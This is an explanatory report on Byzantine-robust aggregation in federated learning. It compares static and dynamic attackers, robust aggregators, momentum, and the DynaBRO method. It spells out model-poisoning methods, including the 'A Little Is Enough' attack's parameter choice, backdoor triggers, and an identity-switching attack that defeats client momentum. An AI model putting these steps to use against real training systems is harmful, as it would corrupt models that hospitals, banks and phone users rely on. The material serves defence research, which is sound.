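# Static and dynamic attackers in federated learning: how robust aggregation is tested against each

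## Federated training, robust aggregators and the ways an attacker can change

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate parties, called clients, which may be hospitals, banks or people's phones. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into a new shared model. *FLGuard* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2024) names Apple's Siri and Google's Gboard keyboard among the services that work this way.

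The records never leave the clients, so the server cannot check how a client computed its update. An attacker who controls a few clients can therefore send numbers that damage the model or plant a hidden flaw in it. Many papers call these clients "Byzantine", after a classical model of faults in distributed computing. A robust aggregator is a rule for combining updates that limits the effect a minority of such clients can have on the model.

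Researchers have mostly tested these rules against a static attacker, which controls a fixed set of compromised clients and applies one attack rule with the same settings in every round. A dynamic attacker changes at least one of these between rounds. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) observe in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* that the vast majority of research assumes the identities of malicious clients never change, although clients join and leave real systems. How well a static test predicts a rule's performance against a dynamic attacker depends on what changes and on whether the rule uses information from one round or many.

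### One communication round

Training runs in communication rounds. The model's parameters at the start of round $t$ are $\theta^t$, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is often in the millions. Each round has four steps.

1. The server chooses $n$ clients and sends them $\theta^t$.
2. Each honest client $i$ trains on its own data, reaches new parameters $\theta_i^t$, and returns the update $x_i^t = \theta_i^t - \theta^t$.
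3. A compromised client that attacks in this round returns whatever vector the attacker chooses.
4. The server applies its aggregator $F$ and sets $\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \eta\,F(x_1^t, \dots, x_n^t)$, where $\eta$ is the server's learning rate.

Papers differ in what the clients send. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) combines whole parameter vectors. In *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), clients send gradients, the directions in which their error grows fastest, and the server steps the opposite way. With $\eta = 1$, combining parameters gives the same new model as combining differences under all the rules below, because adding the same vector to every input adds that vector to the output.

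Step 1 affects how often a compromised client can attack. In the default set-up of *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), every client takes part in every round. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for hidden-flaw attacks, instead samples 10 of 100 clients per round for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 30 of 3,550 for FEMNIST (handwritten characters, grouped by writer). With sampling, a compromised client can attack only in the rounds for which the server selects it.

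According to *CARVY-FL* (2026), an attacker can gain clients either by injecting fake ones or by taking over legitimate ones. In this report, "compromised client" means either kind, including in rounds when it behaves honestly.

### Five combining rules

The standard aggregation rule is the mean. Its original form, Federated Averaging, weights each client by the size of its dataset. Dao and colleagues use equal weights, because a malicious client could overstate how much data it has. Either way, one client can move the mean to any value by sending a large enough number.

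*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) describes the four usual replacements. Let $f$ be the number of malicious updates the server is configured to handle.

- The coordinate-wise median takes each of the $d$ parameters separately and returns the middle value among the clients.
- The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values and averages the $n - 2f$ that remain.
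- The geometric median treats each update as a single point and returns the point $v$ with the smallest total distance to all of them, $\sum_i \|v - x_i\|$. It need not coincide with any client's update.
- Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours and returns the update with the lowest score. A common variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates.

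The trimmed mean and Krum need a value of $f$ in advance. The two medians do not.

Suppose five clients train a model with one parameter. Four honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4, which average 1.0. The fifth also computes 1.0, but reverses the sign, multiplies by four and sends −4.0.

| Rule | Working | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (−4.0 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.4) / 5 | 0.0 |
| Median | middle of −4.0, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.4 | 0.9 |
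| Trimmed mean, $f = 1$ | (0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 3 | 0.87 |

The mean leaves the model unchanged, although four of the five clients sent similar updates. If the attacker had sent −400, the mean would have been −79.2, while the median and trimmed mean would have stayed the same. In one dimension the geometric median equals the ordinary median, and Krum also happens to pick 0.9 here. Neither the median nor the trimmed mean returns 1.0, the mean of the honest updates, so the attacker still causes a small error. The trimmed mean discarded an honest value, 1.4, along with the poisoned one, which moved its result towards the attacker's value.

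### The robustness condition

How large may that small error be? Allouah and colleagues give the definition on which much of the recent theory rests. For $f < n/2$, an aggregator $F$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any subset $S$ of $n - f$ of them,

$$\left\|F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S\right\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \left\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\right\|^2 ,$$

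where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average over $S$. In words: the output's squared distance from the honest mean is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. The inequality has to hold for every subset of that size because the server cannot tell which one is the honest one.

In the example, the variance among honest clients is 0.065. The squared error is about 0.15 times this variance for the median (0.01), about 0.27 times for the trimmed mean, and 15 times for the mean. If the attacker sends −400, the mean's factor rises to roughly 99,000, so no constant $\kappa$ can bound the mean's squared error relative to the variance.

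*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) points out that if the honest clients agree exactly, the right-hand side is zero and a robust aggregator recovers their average exactly. The more they disagree, the further an attacker can shift the result. *ByzFL*, a software library for testing aggregators (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), gives an example with three honest updates that are far apart: (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9). One attacker sends the negative of their mean. The trimmed mean is then (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), which is 1.5 below the honest mean of (4, 5, 6) in every coordinate. Honest clients disagree like this when they hold different kinds of data ("non-IID" data).

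The constant $\kappa$ also grows with the number of attackers. Allouah and colleagues derive the formulas in the second column below, where $r = f/(n - 2f)$ and numerical factors are omitted. The other columns give their values for 20 clients.

| Rule | $\kappa$ | $f = 4$ | $f = 8$ | $f = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $r(1 + r)$ | 0.44 | 6 | 24.75 |
| Krum | $1 + r$ | 1.33 | 3 | 5.5 |
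| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | $(1 + r)^2$ | 1.78 | 9 | 30.25 |
| Lower limit for any rule | $r$ | 0.33 | 2 | 4.5 |

The missing factors differ between rules, so the table shows how each rule's bound changes along its row but cannot rank the rules. Going from four attackers to nine makes the median's bound about 17 times looser and Krum's about four times looser. The median's bound increases more from eight to nine attackers than from four to eight.

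The number of attackers may vary by round. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that a rule robust to an assumed number $\hat{f}$ of attackers is also robust to any smaller number, with the same constant. The proof applies the robustness condition to every subset of size $n - \hat{f}$ of the larger honest group and averages the results. A server can therefore set $\hat{f}$ to the most attackers it expects in any round and keep the guarantee in rounds with fewer. In those rounds, however, the rule may discard many honest values. A trimmed mean set for nine attackers among 20 clients averages only two values per parameter even when nobody attacks.

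(Some papers state robustness with two other constants, $\delta$ for the malicious fraction and $c$ for the quality of the rule, and measure honest disagreement by the distances between pairs of updates. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) gives the conversion: $c\,\delta = \frac{\kappa}{2}(1 - 1/|H|)$, where $|H|$ is the number of honest clients.)

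The condition limits the size of the error in each round, but errors can still add up across rounds. Suppose the median in the example returns 0.9 instead of 1.0 in each of 100 rounds. Every round satisfies the condition with the same constant, yet the model ends up ten honest steps short. If the error had been +0.1 in half the rounds and −0.1 in the others, the condition would have held just as well, but the shortfall would have been zero. A memoryless aggregator, which uses only the current round's updates, cannot tell the two cases apart. All five rules above are memoryless in their basic form. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore argue for history-using aggregators, which also draw on earlier rounds, for example through momentum (a running average of each client's updates).

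### Basic attacks and two measures

Four simple attacks recur in the experiments. Karakulev and colleagues use all of them, with these settings:

- Random noise. The client sends Gaussian noise in place of its update, with a variance four times the square of the honest update's size.
- Sign flipping. The client computes its honest update $g$ and sends $-4g$, so that the model moves towards higher error.
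- Label flipping. The client trains normally on wrong labels. Each label $y$ becomes $y + 1$, and the last class wraps round to the first, so that among handwritten digits a 0 becomes a 1 and a 9 becomes a 0.
- Backdoor. The client adds a trigger, here two short parallel strokes near the top left corner, to images of class 0 and relabels them as class 8. It trains on the poisoned images alone and then on a mixture with clean ones. Karakulev and colleagues found that the first stage alone hurt ordinary accuracy too much and that the second alone rarely made the backdoor work.

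The first three attacks are untargeted, meaning that the attacker wants to make the model worse in general. A backdoor is targeted, and *CARVY-FL* treats it as the main threat because the model still works on ordinary inputs, so the attack can go unnoticed. Label flipping requires access only to the client's data, whereas sign flipping and random noise require control over what the client sends.

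Evaluating a backdoor attack requires both test accuracy and attack success rate. Test accuracy is the fraction of ordinary, unseen inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the fraction of inputs carrying the attacker's trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. When 4 of 20 clients planted a backdoor in a digit classifier and the server used the plain mean, Karakulev and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.99 and an attack success rate of 0.98. With 8 of 20 and the coordinate-wise median, one of their runs ended with an attack success rate of 0.00, but the accuracy was 0.10, no better than guessing among ten digits.

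Results also depend on when in the run they are measured. Dao and colleagues attack for 300 rounds and average the success rate over the last 30. They also report the highest rate in any round and the backdoor's lifespan, which is how many rounds the rate stays above 50% after the attack stops. González and colleagues take the best test accuracy that an aggregator reaches at any point in training under each attack, and report the lowest of these across attacks. That is a sensible summary for an attacker who is active from the start. It would hardly reflect the damage from an attacker who waits until the model is good and then wrecks it, because the best accuracy came before the damage.

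### What can change between rounds

The most familiar thing an attacker can change is whether a compromised client attacks in a given round. An intermittent attacker's clients send poisoned updates in some rounds and honest ones in others. Karakulev and colleagues include this case, reasoning that real adversaries may attack only occasionally to evade detection. A simpler version is a delayed start, as in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026), where one client behaves normally through a warm-up phase and then begins to falsify the training loss it reports. The benchmark by Dao and colleagues distinguishes three schedules found in earlier literature: an attack in a single round, an attack at regular intervals, and an attack by all compromised clients throughout a window of rounds.

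Identity switching changes which clients are malicious. Dorfman and colleagues write $\mathcal{G}_t$ for the set of honest clients in round $t$. This set is the same in every round of a static setting. In their setting, clients 1 to 4 might be malicious in one round and clients 5 to 8 in the next, while the malicious fraction stays constant. An adversary may cause the switch deliberately, or it may happen because a software update opens a security hole on one machine and closes it on another. *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (2021) has a probabilistic variant, in which the adversary assigns each compromised client a role and the client changes that role with some probability.

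Intermittent attacks are easy to confuse with identity switching, but the difference matters for the theory. A proof that assumes a fixed set of malicious clients usually lets them send anything, including honest updates. Such a proof therefore covers four compromised clients that sometimes behave honestly. It doesn't cover the case where four other clients later replace them as attackers, even if the number of poisoned updates per round stays the same.

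The number of attackers can also vary. The active attacker share is the fraction of updates in one round that are poisoned, and the attacker cap is the largest share that an experiment allows. The dynamic case in Karakulev and colleagues has a cap of 9 in 20 (45%), but the share in a given round may be lower. The share can vary by chance too. In the CIFAR-10 set-up of Dao and colleagues, 10 of 100 clients are compromised and 10 clients are drawn at random each round, so the server receives one poisoned update per round on average, but none in some rounds and several in others.

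The attack itself can also change. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) tests a time-varying attacker whose method changes at random each epoch (a pass through the training data), and one of the options is not to attack. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) alternates between attack methods, and notes that this can happen because the server samples different participants each round.

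An attacker may also keep the method and change its strength. Lee and colleagues write a poisoned update as $g + \gamma p$, where $g$ is an honest update, $p$ is a harmful direction and $\gamma$ is the strength. A re-tuned attack recomputes the strength or the direction each round from that round's updates. González and colleagues implement this for two published attacks. Their program tries a range of strengths against the current honest updates and keeps the one that pushes the aggregator's output furthest from the honest mean.

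The last difference is whether the attacker's choice depends on what happened earlier. An attacker who picks methods at random changes constantly but doesn't respond to earlier rounds. In IBA, a backdoor attack that Dao and colleagues include, malicious clients train a trigger generator until the attack succeeds often enough on their local model. That model starts from the current global one, so the amount of training still needed depends on what earlier rounds have already planted. An attacker can also plan for an effect that accumulates over many rounds without reacting to any of them. In the attack that Karimireddy and colleagues describe, malicious clients hide a small push inside the honest clients' noise and repeat it every round, with no need to watch the result.

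### Competing uses of "static" and "dynamic"

Researchers use "static" and "dynamic" in different ways, so two papers that both report results against "dynamic" attacks may have tested unrelated things. Dorfman and colleagues use "dynamic" to describe changes in the attackers' identities, while Karakulev and colleagues use it to describe changes in their activity. Lee and colleagues run two attacks, STAT-OPT and DYN-OPT, both with 20% of the clients in each round malicious. In their paper, "dynamic" refers to the strength of the attack, which the attacker optimises against the server's aggregator. Dao and colleagues call a backdoor attack dynamic when the attacker keeps optimising the trigger instead of using a fixed pixel pattern.

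Related terms can also mislead. *On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning* (2021) uses "static attack" only for attacks with a fixed ratio of malicious clients. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) classifies every attack that spans several rounds as "multiple or adaptive", even if the attacker does exactly the same thing each round.

| Work | Term | What it describes | Who attacks, and when |
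|---|---|---|---|
| Dorfman and colleagues | dynamic | identities of malicious clients | changes between rounds |
| Karakulev and colleagues | dynamic | clients alternate between attack and honesty | changes between rounds |
| Lee and colleagues | dynamic | strength optimised against the aggregator | 20% of clients in every round |
| Dao and colleagues | dynamic | trigger re-optimised | compromised clients, whenever selected |
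| González and colleagues | adaptive | strength re-tuned to current updates | not part of the term |
| *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* | adaptive | attack in more than one round | all rounds or a portion |

Sometimes the server's defence changes during training. Lee and colleagues filter updates with a learned model and retrain it every $k$ rounds, which gives 300 successive filters over 1,500 rounds when $k = 5$. The library of González and colleagues includes "static clipping" and "adaptive robust clipping", two defences that limit the length of updates before the server combines them. Here "static" and "adaptive" describe the clipping, not the attacker.

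A fixed attack rule can produce a different message in each round. Under sign flipping with a factor of four, a client whose honest update would have been 1.0 sends −4.0. Later in training, when the model has nearly settled and the honest update has shrunk to 0.3, the same client sends −1.2. The messages differ because the model changes, but the rule and its setting stay the same, so this attacker is static. A re-tuned attack also follows a fixed rule, namely "search for the most harmful strength", so the boundary is partly a convention. Here, an attacker counts as static if its settings stay the same, and the purpose of the search is to change them. The word "static" alone doesn't specify which clients were compromised, when they attacked, or with what settings, so a report of an experiment needs to include all three.

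## What has been proved about persistent attackers and switching identities

A dynamic attacker can change its clients, method and strength between rounds, but it can also keep them all fixed, as a static attacker does. Static attacks are therefore a subset of dynamic ones. If both attackers have the same limit on malicious clients and the same information, the worst dynamic attack does at least as much harm as the worst static attack, whatever aggregator the server uses.

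A particular changing schedule may still be weaker than a static attack. An attacker who poisons every other round sends half as many poisoned updates as one who poisons every round. So if a dynamic attack does less damage than a static one in some experiment, the attacker picked a poor schedule, and the result doesn't show that the server is safer against dynamic attackers in general.

Proofs are more useful here because a proof covers every attack that its assumptions allow. Most assume a fixed set of malicious clients, so they cover an attacker who attacks intermittently, changes method, re-tunes the attack's strength or plans fifty rounds ahead, provided it keeps the same clients. They do not cover identity switching.

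### How a small bias adds up

In the earlier example, a median that fell 0.1 short in every round was 10 short after 100 rounds. Noise can hide such a bias only for a while. Suppose that sampling noise from honest clients makes the aggregator's output vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each round, so that a bias of 0.1 is well within the normal variation. If the noise is independent from round to round, it partly cancels, and the standard deviation of its sum grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The accumulated bias exceeds this standard deviation after about six rounds. By round 100 the standard deviation is √100 × 0.25 = 2.5, and the bias is four times as large. An attacker who pushed in only half of the rounds would still accumulate a bias of 5, twice the standard deviation.

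The sum of 10 assumes that nothing pulls the model back. Honest gradients usually do, because they grow as the model moves away from its optimum. For the loss $f(x) = \mu x^2/2$, the gradient is $\mu x$, so under a constant bias $b$ the model settles where the gradient cancels the bias, at a distance $b/\mu$ from the optimum, with an excess loss of $b^2/(2\mu)$. With $b = 0.1$, the distance is 10 for a flat loss ($\mu = 0.01$) but only 0.1 for a steep one ($\mu = 1$), which hardly matters.

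According to Dorfman and colleagues, malicious clients can hide a bias of order $\sigma\sqrt{\delta}$ per round, where $\sigma$ is the typical deviation of an honest gradient from the true one and $\delta$ is the malicious fraction. Substituting this for $b$ gives an excess loss of about $\delta\sigma^2/(2\mu)$, however long training continues.

### The "A Little Is Enough" attack

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built an attack on this principle, now usually called ALIE. Earlier attacks sent values far from the honest ones, and the defences of the time looked for outliers. In ALIE, all malicious clients send the same vector, which differs from the honest mean by a small multiple $z$ of the honest standard deviation in every parameter. The attacker chooses $z$ as follows, for $n$ clients of which $m$ are malicious:

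1. Count how many honest clients the attacker needs on its side for a majority: $s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - m$. With 24 malicious clients out of 50, $s = 2$.
2. Find the largest $z$ for which a standard normal variable stays below $z$ with probability less than $(n - s)/n$. Here that is 0.96, so $z = 1.75$.
3. In each round, estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of every parameter $j$, and send $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$ from every malicious client.

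The idea is that a couple of honest clients will happen to lie even further out than the attacker's value, which makes that value the median. (The formula is a little optimistic. Only 26 of the 50 clients are honest, so on average just one of them lies beyond 1.75 standard deviations. Dorfman and colleagues use $z \approx 1.22$ for 8 malicious clients out of 17, which matches a version that counts honest clients only.)

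Krum, which selects the single client update closest to the others, fails for a different reason. With millions of parameters, every honest update is far from the mean in at least some of them. The malicious update differs only slightly from the mean in each parameter, so its total distance to the other updates can be the smallest.

When all clients draw from the same data distribution, the attacker doesn't need to see the honest updates, because it can estimate their mean and spread from the clients it controls. Baruch and colleagues found that 20% malicious clients were enough to reduce a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%. The same method could plant backdoors without hurting accuracy if the attacker chose a harmful direction within the permitted range.

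This attacker is static, since its clients, rule and $z$ stay the same throughout. A static attacker can therefore exploit an aggregator's lack of memory.

### Why memoryless rules cannot converge

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the weakness extends beyond the rules that ALIE beat. Their theorem covers every algorithm whose output stays the same when the clients' messages are shuffled within each round. All memoryless aggregators have this property, because a client's label is useful only if the server links it to earlier rounds. For any such algorithm, there is a bowl-shaped problem with curvature at least $\mu$ on which the expected excess loss after $t$ rounds is at least of the order of $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$. This is the same floor as in the calculation above, and more training does not lower it.

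A small example gives the reason. Imagine two situations:

- All clients are honest. Each gradient is 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise, so the true mean is 0.1.
- Honest clients always send 0, so the true mean is 0. About 10% of the clients are malicious and send 1.

In both cases, roughly a tenth of the messages the server receives are 1 and the rest are 0. If the server ignores who sent them, it cannot tell whether the 1s are rare but genuine observations or made up. Any answer it gives is therefore wrong by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases, in every round.

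The server can solve this problem by remembering what each client sent in earlier rounds. Over 100 rounds, each client in the all-honest case averages about 0.1, give or take 0.03. In the other case, most clients average 0 and a few average 1, so the server can easily separate the groups.

The theorem requires the number of malicious clients, $\delta n$, to be at least $4(1 + \log t)$. In the example, the attacker needs spare clients to imitate rounds in which chance produces more ones than usual. With natural logarithms and 1,000 rounds, the minimum is 32 malicious clients. Karimireddy and colleagues used 5 or 11 in their own experiments, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to those experiments. Even so, every memoryless rule they tested lost a significant amount of accuracy under ALIE on CIFAR-10.

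Failure to converge means that the error stays above a floor. A model at that floor may be useless or only a bit worse, depending on the noise, the fraction of clients that are malicious, and how flat the loss is.

### Momentum as a defence

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is for each client $i$ to send a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

$$m_i^t = (1 - \beta)\,g_i^t + \beta\,m_i^{t-1} .$$

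The server then applies a robust aggregator to these momentum vectors. Their memory lasts roughly $1/(1-\beta)$ rounds, which is 10 rounds for $\beta = 0.9$ and 100 for $\beta = 0.99$.

Averaging shrinks the honest clients' noise but does not shrink an attacker's constant shift. With $\beta = 0.9$, the variance of an honest client's noise settles at $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$, or 1/19, of its original value, so the standard deviation falls to 23% of its original value. An attacker who could previously hide a shift of one standard deviation can now hide a shift less than a quarter as large.

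For a fixed malicious set and clients with identically distributed data, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient then falls towards zero in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \delta\right)} ,$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds. The floor has gone. Malicious clients now only slow training down, and adding more honest clients does not remove the slowdown as long as $\delta$ stays the same. The proof works for any aggregator that meets their robustness condition, but it needs $1 - \beta$ to shrink like $1/\sqrt{T}$. In other words, the memory has to grow to about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds.

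They tested this with 25 clients training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Momentum generally helped every aggregator, most of all against ALIE and a related attack, inner-product manipulation, in which malicious clients send a scaled-down negative of the honest average. Their own aggregator, centred clipping, did best in almost all cases. It starts from the previous round's output, shortens any client's deviation from it that exceeds a set radius, and then adds the average of the deviations. The proof for this aggregator allows at most 10% malicious clients, but the experiments had 20%, and 44% for inner-product manipulation. The good results therefore don't confirm the theorem, but they are evidence that the aggregator can work with more malicious clients than the theorem allows.

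The defence is weaker when clients hold different data. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) notes that such differences make the clients' momentum vectors diverge, which degrades or even breaks robust aggregation. Averaging over time removes random noise but not lasting differences in the data, such as those between two hospitals' patients.

### What memory costs when attackers move

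These results depend on the same clients being malicious in every round. If the attacker in the example with ones and zeros instead picks a new 10% of clients each round, every client sends a 1 about once in ten rounds, exactly as when all clients are honest. The server then can't tell the two situations apart, even with a full record of who sent what. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that if the malicious set may change every round, their lower bound applies to all algorithms and convergence is impossible.

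They didn't consider this a serious practical problem, since a server can prevent impersonation by registering participants in advance. But registration does little against an attacker who breaks into one registered device after another.

Occasional switches leave room for a defence, but memory becomes a liability. If a client sends poison for a long time and then turns honest, its momentum still contains the poison. With $\beta = 0.9$, the weight remaining after ten honest rounds is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Say that the poisoned momentum was −4 and every honest gradient is 1. After ten honest rounds the momentum is 0.35 × (−4) + 0.65 × 1 = −0.74. The client has done nothing wrong for ten rounds and still pushes the model the wrong way. The sign only becomes correct in the sixteenth round. With $\beta = 0.99$, about 90% of the poison's weight remains after ten rounds, and it takes 105 rounds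 to reach 35%. (This assumes that the old momentum survives the client's recovery. A client that wiped its memory on turning honest would avoid the problem, but it would have to know that someone had compromised it.)

Dorfman and colleagues use this to construct an attack that defeats momentum with few switches. The attack involves three clients, or three equal groups of clients, one of which is malicious at any time. Here $\alpha = 1 - \beta$.

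1. The attacker controls the first client for $1/(3\alpha)$ rounds and brings the bias in its momentum to a chosen vector $v$.
2. It moves to the second client and does the same, then to the third. Meanwhile, the bias in the clients it has left decays.
3. It returns to the first client after $2/(3\alpha)$ rounds of absence. For $\alpha \le 1/6$, at least 48% of the bias is still there, and the attacker tops it up.

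From the second cycle onwards, each of the three momentum vectors always contains between 48% and 100% of $v$. No aggregator that uses only these vectors can recover the honest direction, even though two thirds of the clients are honest in every round. Since the recommended $\alpha$ is about $1/\sqrt{T}$, the attack needs only on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ switches.

In a simulation on a two-parameter quadratic loss, run for 3,000 rounds with 20 random seeds, the error under the switching attack levelled off above the optimum for every momentum setting, and a greater attack strength $v$ led to a larger final error. When the first client alone was malicious throughout, the final error showed no such dependence on $v$. Both attacks were limited to one client in three, so this is close to a clean comparison. The switching attacker sent much larger vectors in some rounds, up to $v/\alpha$ instead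 of $v$, but that shouldn't explain the difference, because a single fixed outlier can't move a median of three outside the range of the two honest values.

### How far back each method looks

A method with a shorter memory lets a client recover faster. Dorfman and colleagues compare the memory length of their method, DynaBRO, with that of three others. Two of these keep explicit records on each client. ByzantineSGD, which works only for convex losses, uses records from the entire run, while SafeguardSGD, from *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020), uses long windows.

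| Method | Information it stores on each client | Window | Rounds or gradients for $T$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByzantineSGD | statistics over the whole run | $T$ | 10,000 |
| SafeguardSGD | sums of gradients | $T^{5/8}$ | 316 |
| Client momentum | running average of gradients | $\sqrt{T}$ | 100 |
| DynaBRO | one batch of gradients at the current model | $\log T$ on average | 13 |

The last column leaves out constants and minor factors and takes the logarithm to base 2, so it gives orders of magnitude only.

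To detect accumulated bias, SafeguardSGD has the server add up each client's gradients over a window and compare each sum with that of a typical client. Honest clients' sums differ by an amount that grows with the square root of the window's length, whereas the effect of a steady push grows in proportion to the length. The server excludes any client whose sum deviates by more than a threshold that also grows with the square root of the length. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this never excludes an honest client. A malicious client can avoid exclusion only if it does little harm.

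In their theory, exclusion is permanent, which makes sense if malicious clients stay malicious. If identities switch, the server keeps excluding clients that have recovered, and it may run out of clients. A version with resets clears the record at the end of each window. Dorfman and colleagues point out that this version can handle switches at those boundaries, but an attacker has no reason to switch only then.

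### How DynaBRO works

DynaBRO reduces the noise that can hide an attack, without using old gradients. If every honest client averaged $N$ gradients at the current model before reporting, the noise would shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, as it does with momentum, and corrupted gradients from earlier rounds could not affect the update. But Dorfman and colleagues calculate that making the bias low enough this way would take about $T$ gradients per client in each of $T$ rounds, or $T^2$ in total.

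They get nearly the same effect much more cheaply with a multi-level Monte Carlo estimator, a statistical technique that usually takes a small sample and occasionally a very large one. Each round goes as follows:

1. The server draws a random level $J$, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on.
2. Each honest client computes $2^J$ gradients at the current model. From these, it forms averages over 1, $2^{J-1}$ and $2^J$ gradients.
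3. The server applies an ordinary robust aggregator, such as the median, separately to the three sets of averages. Call the results $\hat g^0$, $\hat g^{J-1}$ and $\hat g^J$.
4. The server updates the model with $\hat g^0 + 2^J(\hat g^J - \hat g^{J-1})$. If $2^J$ would exceed $T$, it uses $\hat g^0$ alone.

The factor $2^J$ exactly offsets the low probability of drawing level $J$, so each level $j$ contributes the difference $\hat g^j - \hat g^{j-1}$ once in expectation. Adding up these differences cancels everything except the result for the largest batch. The update therefore has the low bias of a batch of about $T$ gradients, while each client computes at most $1 + \tfrac{3}{2}\log_2 T$ gradients per round in expectation. For $T = 1{,}024$, this bound is 16 gradients per round, or about 16,000 over the run, compared with about a million for the direct approach. However, the update is somewhat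 noisier, with a variance that grows with $\log T$.

A switch midway through step 2 would undermine this. Suppose 8 of 17 clients are malicious during the first half of a batch and 8 others during the second half. Only 8 are malicious at any moment, but 16 of the 17 averages contain poison, so the aggregator's guarantee no longer holds and the factor $2^J$ multiplies the damage.

The fail-safe filter limits this. Between honest batches, $\hat g^J$ and $\hat g^{J-1}$ should differ by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{2^J}$. If they differ by more than a threshold on that scale, the server discards the correction and uses $\hat g^0$, which takes only one gradient per client, so no client can switch partway through it. When nobody switches during the batch, the check fails with probability at most $1/(2mT)$ at any given level, where $m$ is now the total number of clients.

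### How many switches it tolerates

Let $|\tau_d|$ be the number of rounds with a switch inside them, and $V$ the largest possible distance between an honest gradient and the true one. Dorfman and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient over the run is at most of the order of

$$V\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{T}} \;+\; V^2\gamma\,\frac{|\tau_d|}{T} ,$$

if one ignores logarithms and the shape of the loss. Here $\gamma = 2\kappa + 1/m$, with $\kappa$ the aggregator's robustness constant. The first term is the rate for a fixed malicious set. The second is the cost of switching. With $T = 10{,}000$ and everything else set to 1, the first term is 0.01, and 100 switching rounds add another 0.01. With 1,000 switching rounds the second term is ten times the first, and with 10,000 it doesn't shrink at all. Hence the headline result that DynaBRO tolerates about $\sqrt{T}$ switching rounds at no loss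 in the rate.

The quantity $|\tau_d|$ counts only rounds in which identities change between two gradient computations for the same model update. If identities change only between updates, the simpler version without the filter is enough and the analysis for fixed identities still holds, even with a new malicious set after every update. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which gives each client one gradient per round, because DynaBRO lets clients compute many gradients while identities stay fixed. In the example with ones and zeros, honest clients who average 128 gradients all report about 0.1, give or take 0.03, so the attacker can no longer pass off a 1 as a rare observation. The theorem's guarantee therefore depends on the attacker not switching identities too often relative to the time a batch takes.

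The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- All honest clients draw from the same data distribution. Dorfman and colleagues acknowledge that a direct extension to different data gives poor bounds. This is the biggest gap for federated learning, where clients' data usually differ.
- An honest gradient never deviates from the true one by more than $V$. The momentum proof needs only a limit on the variance. The server also has to know $V$ in order to set the filter.
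- The malicious fraction is the same in every round and below one half.

The constants are also large. For 17 clients, 5,000 rounds and 71 switching rounds (about $\sqrt{T}$), the switching term in the full theorem is more than 250 times $V^2\gamma$, and so at least 15 times $V^2$. The bound shows how the error scales with the number of switches, but it is too loose to certify a training run of that size.

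A second version of DynaBRO adjusts its own learning rate, so the server does not need the malicious fraction as an input, but this version is proved to tolerate fewer switches. Dorfman and colleagues leave open whether such adaptivity always lowers the tolerance for switches.

### Two switching schedules

The accompanying experiments compare DynaBRO against client momentum and against plain training without momentum. Every method used the same total number of gradient computations and was run with five random seeds. The paper plots the accuracies and describes them in words.

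In the Periodic(K) schedule, the attacker draws a new random set of malicious clients every $K$ rounds. The experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8 of the 17 clients were malicious and flipped the sign of their gradients. The server used a trimmed mean. $K$ was 5, 10, 20, 100 or infinite, where infinite $K$ means a static attacker. DynaBRO's final accuracy was about the same for every $K$. Momentum with $\beta = 0.99$ failed even at $K = 100$, while $\beta = 0.9$ still did well at $K = 20$. When $K$ was shorter than the memory length of $1/(1-\beta)$ rounds, momentum did no better than random guessing.

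This may be because most momentum vectors contain poison if the memory spans the periods before and after a random redraw of the attackers. After one redraw, an average of 12.2 of the 17 clients have been malicious in at least one of the two periods, although no more than 47% are malicious at any one time.

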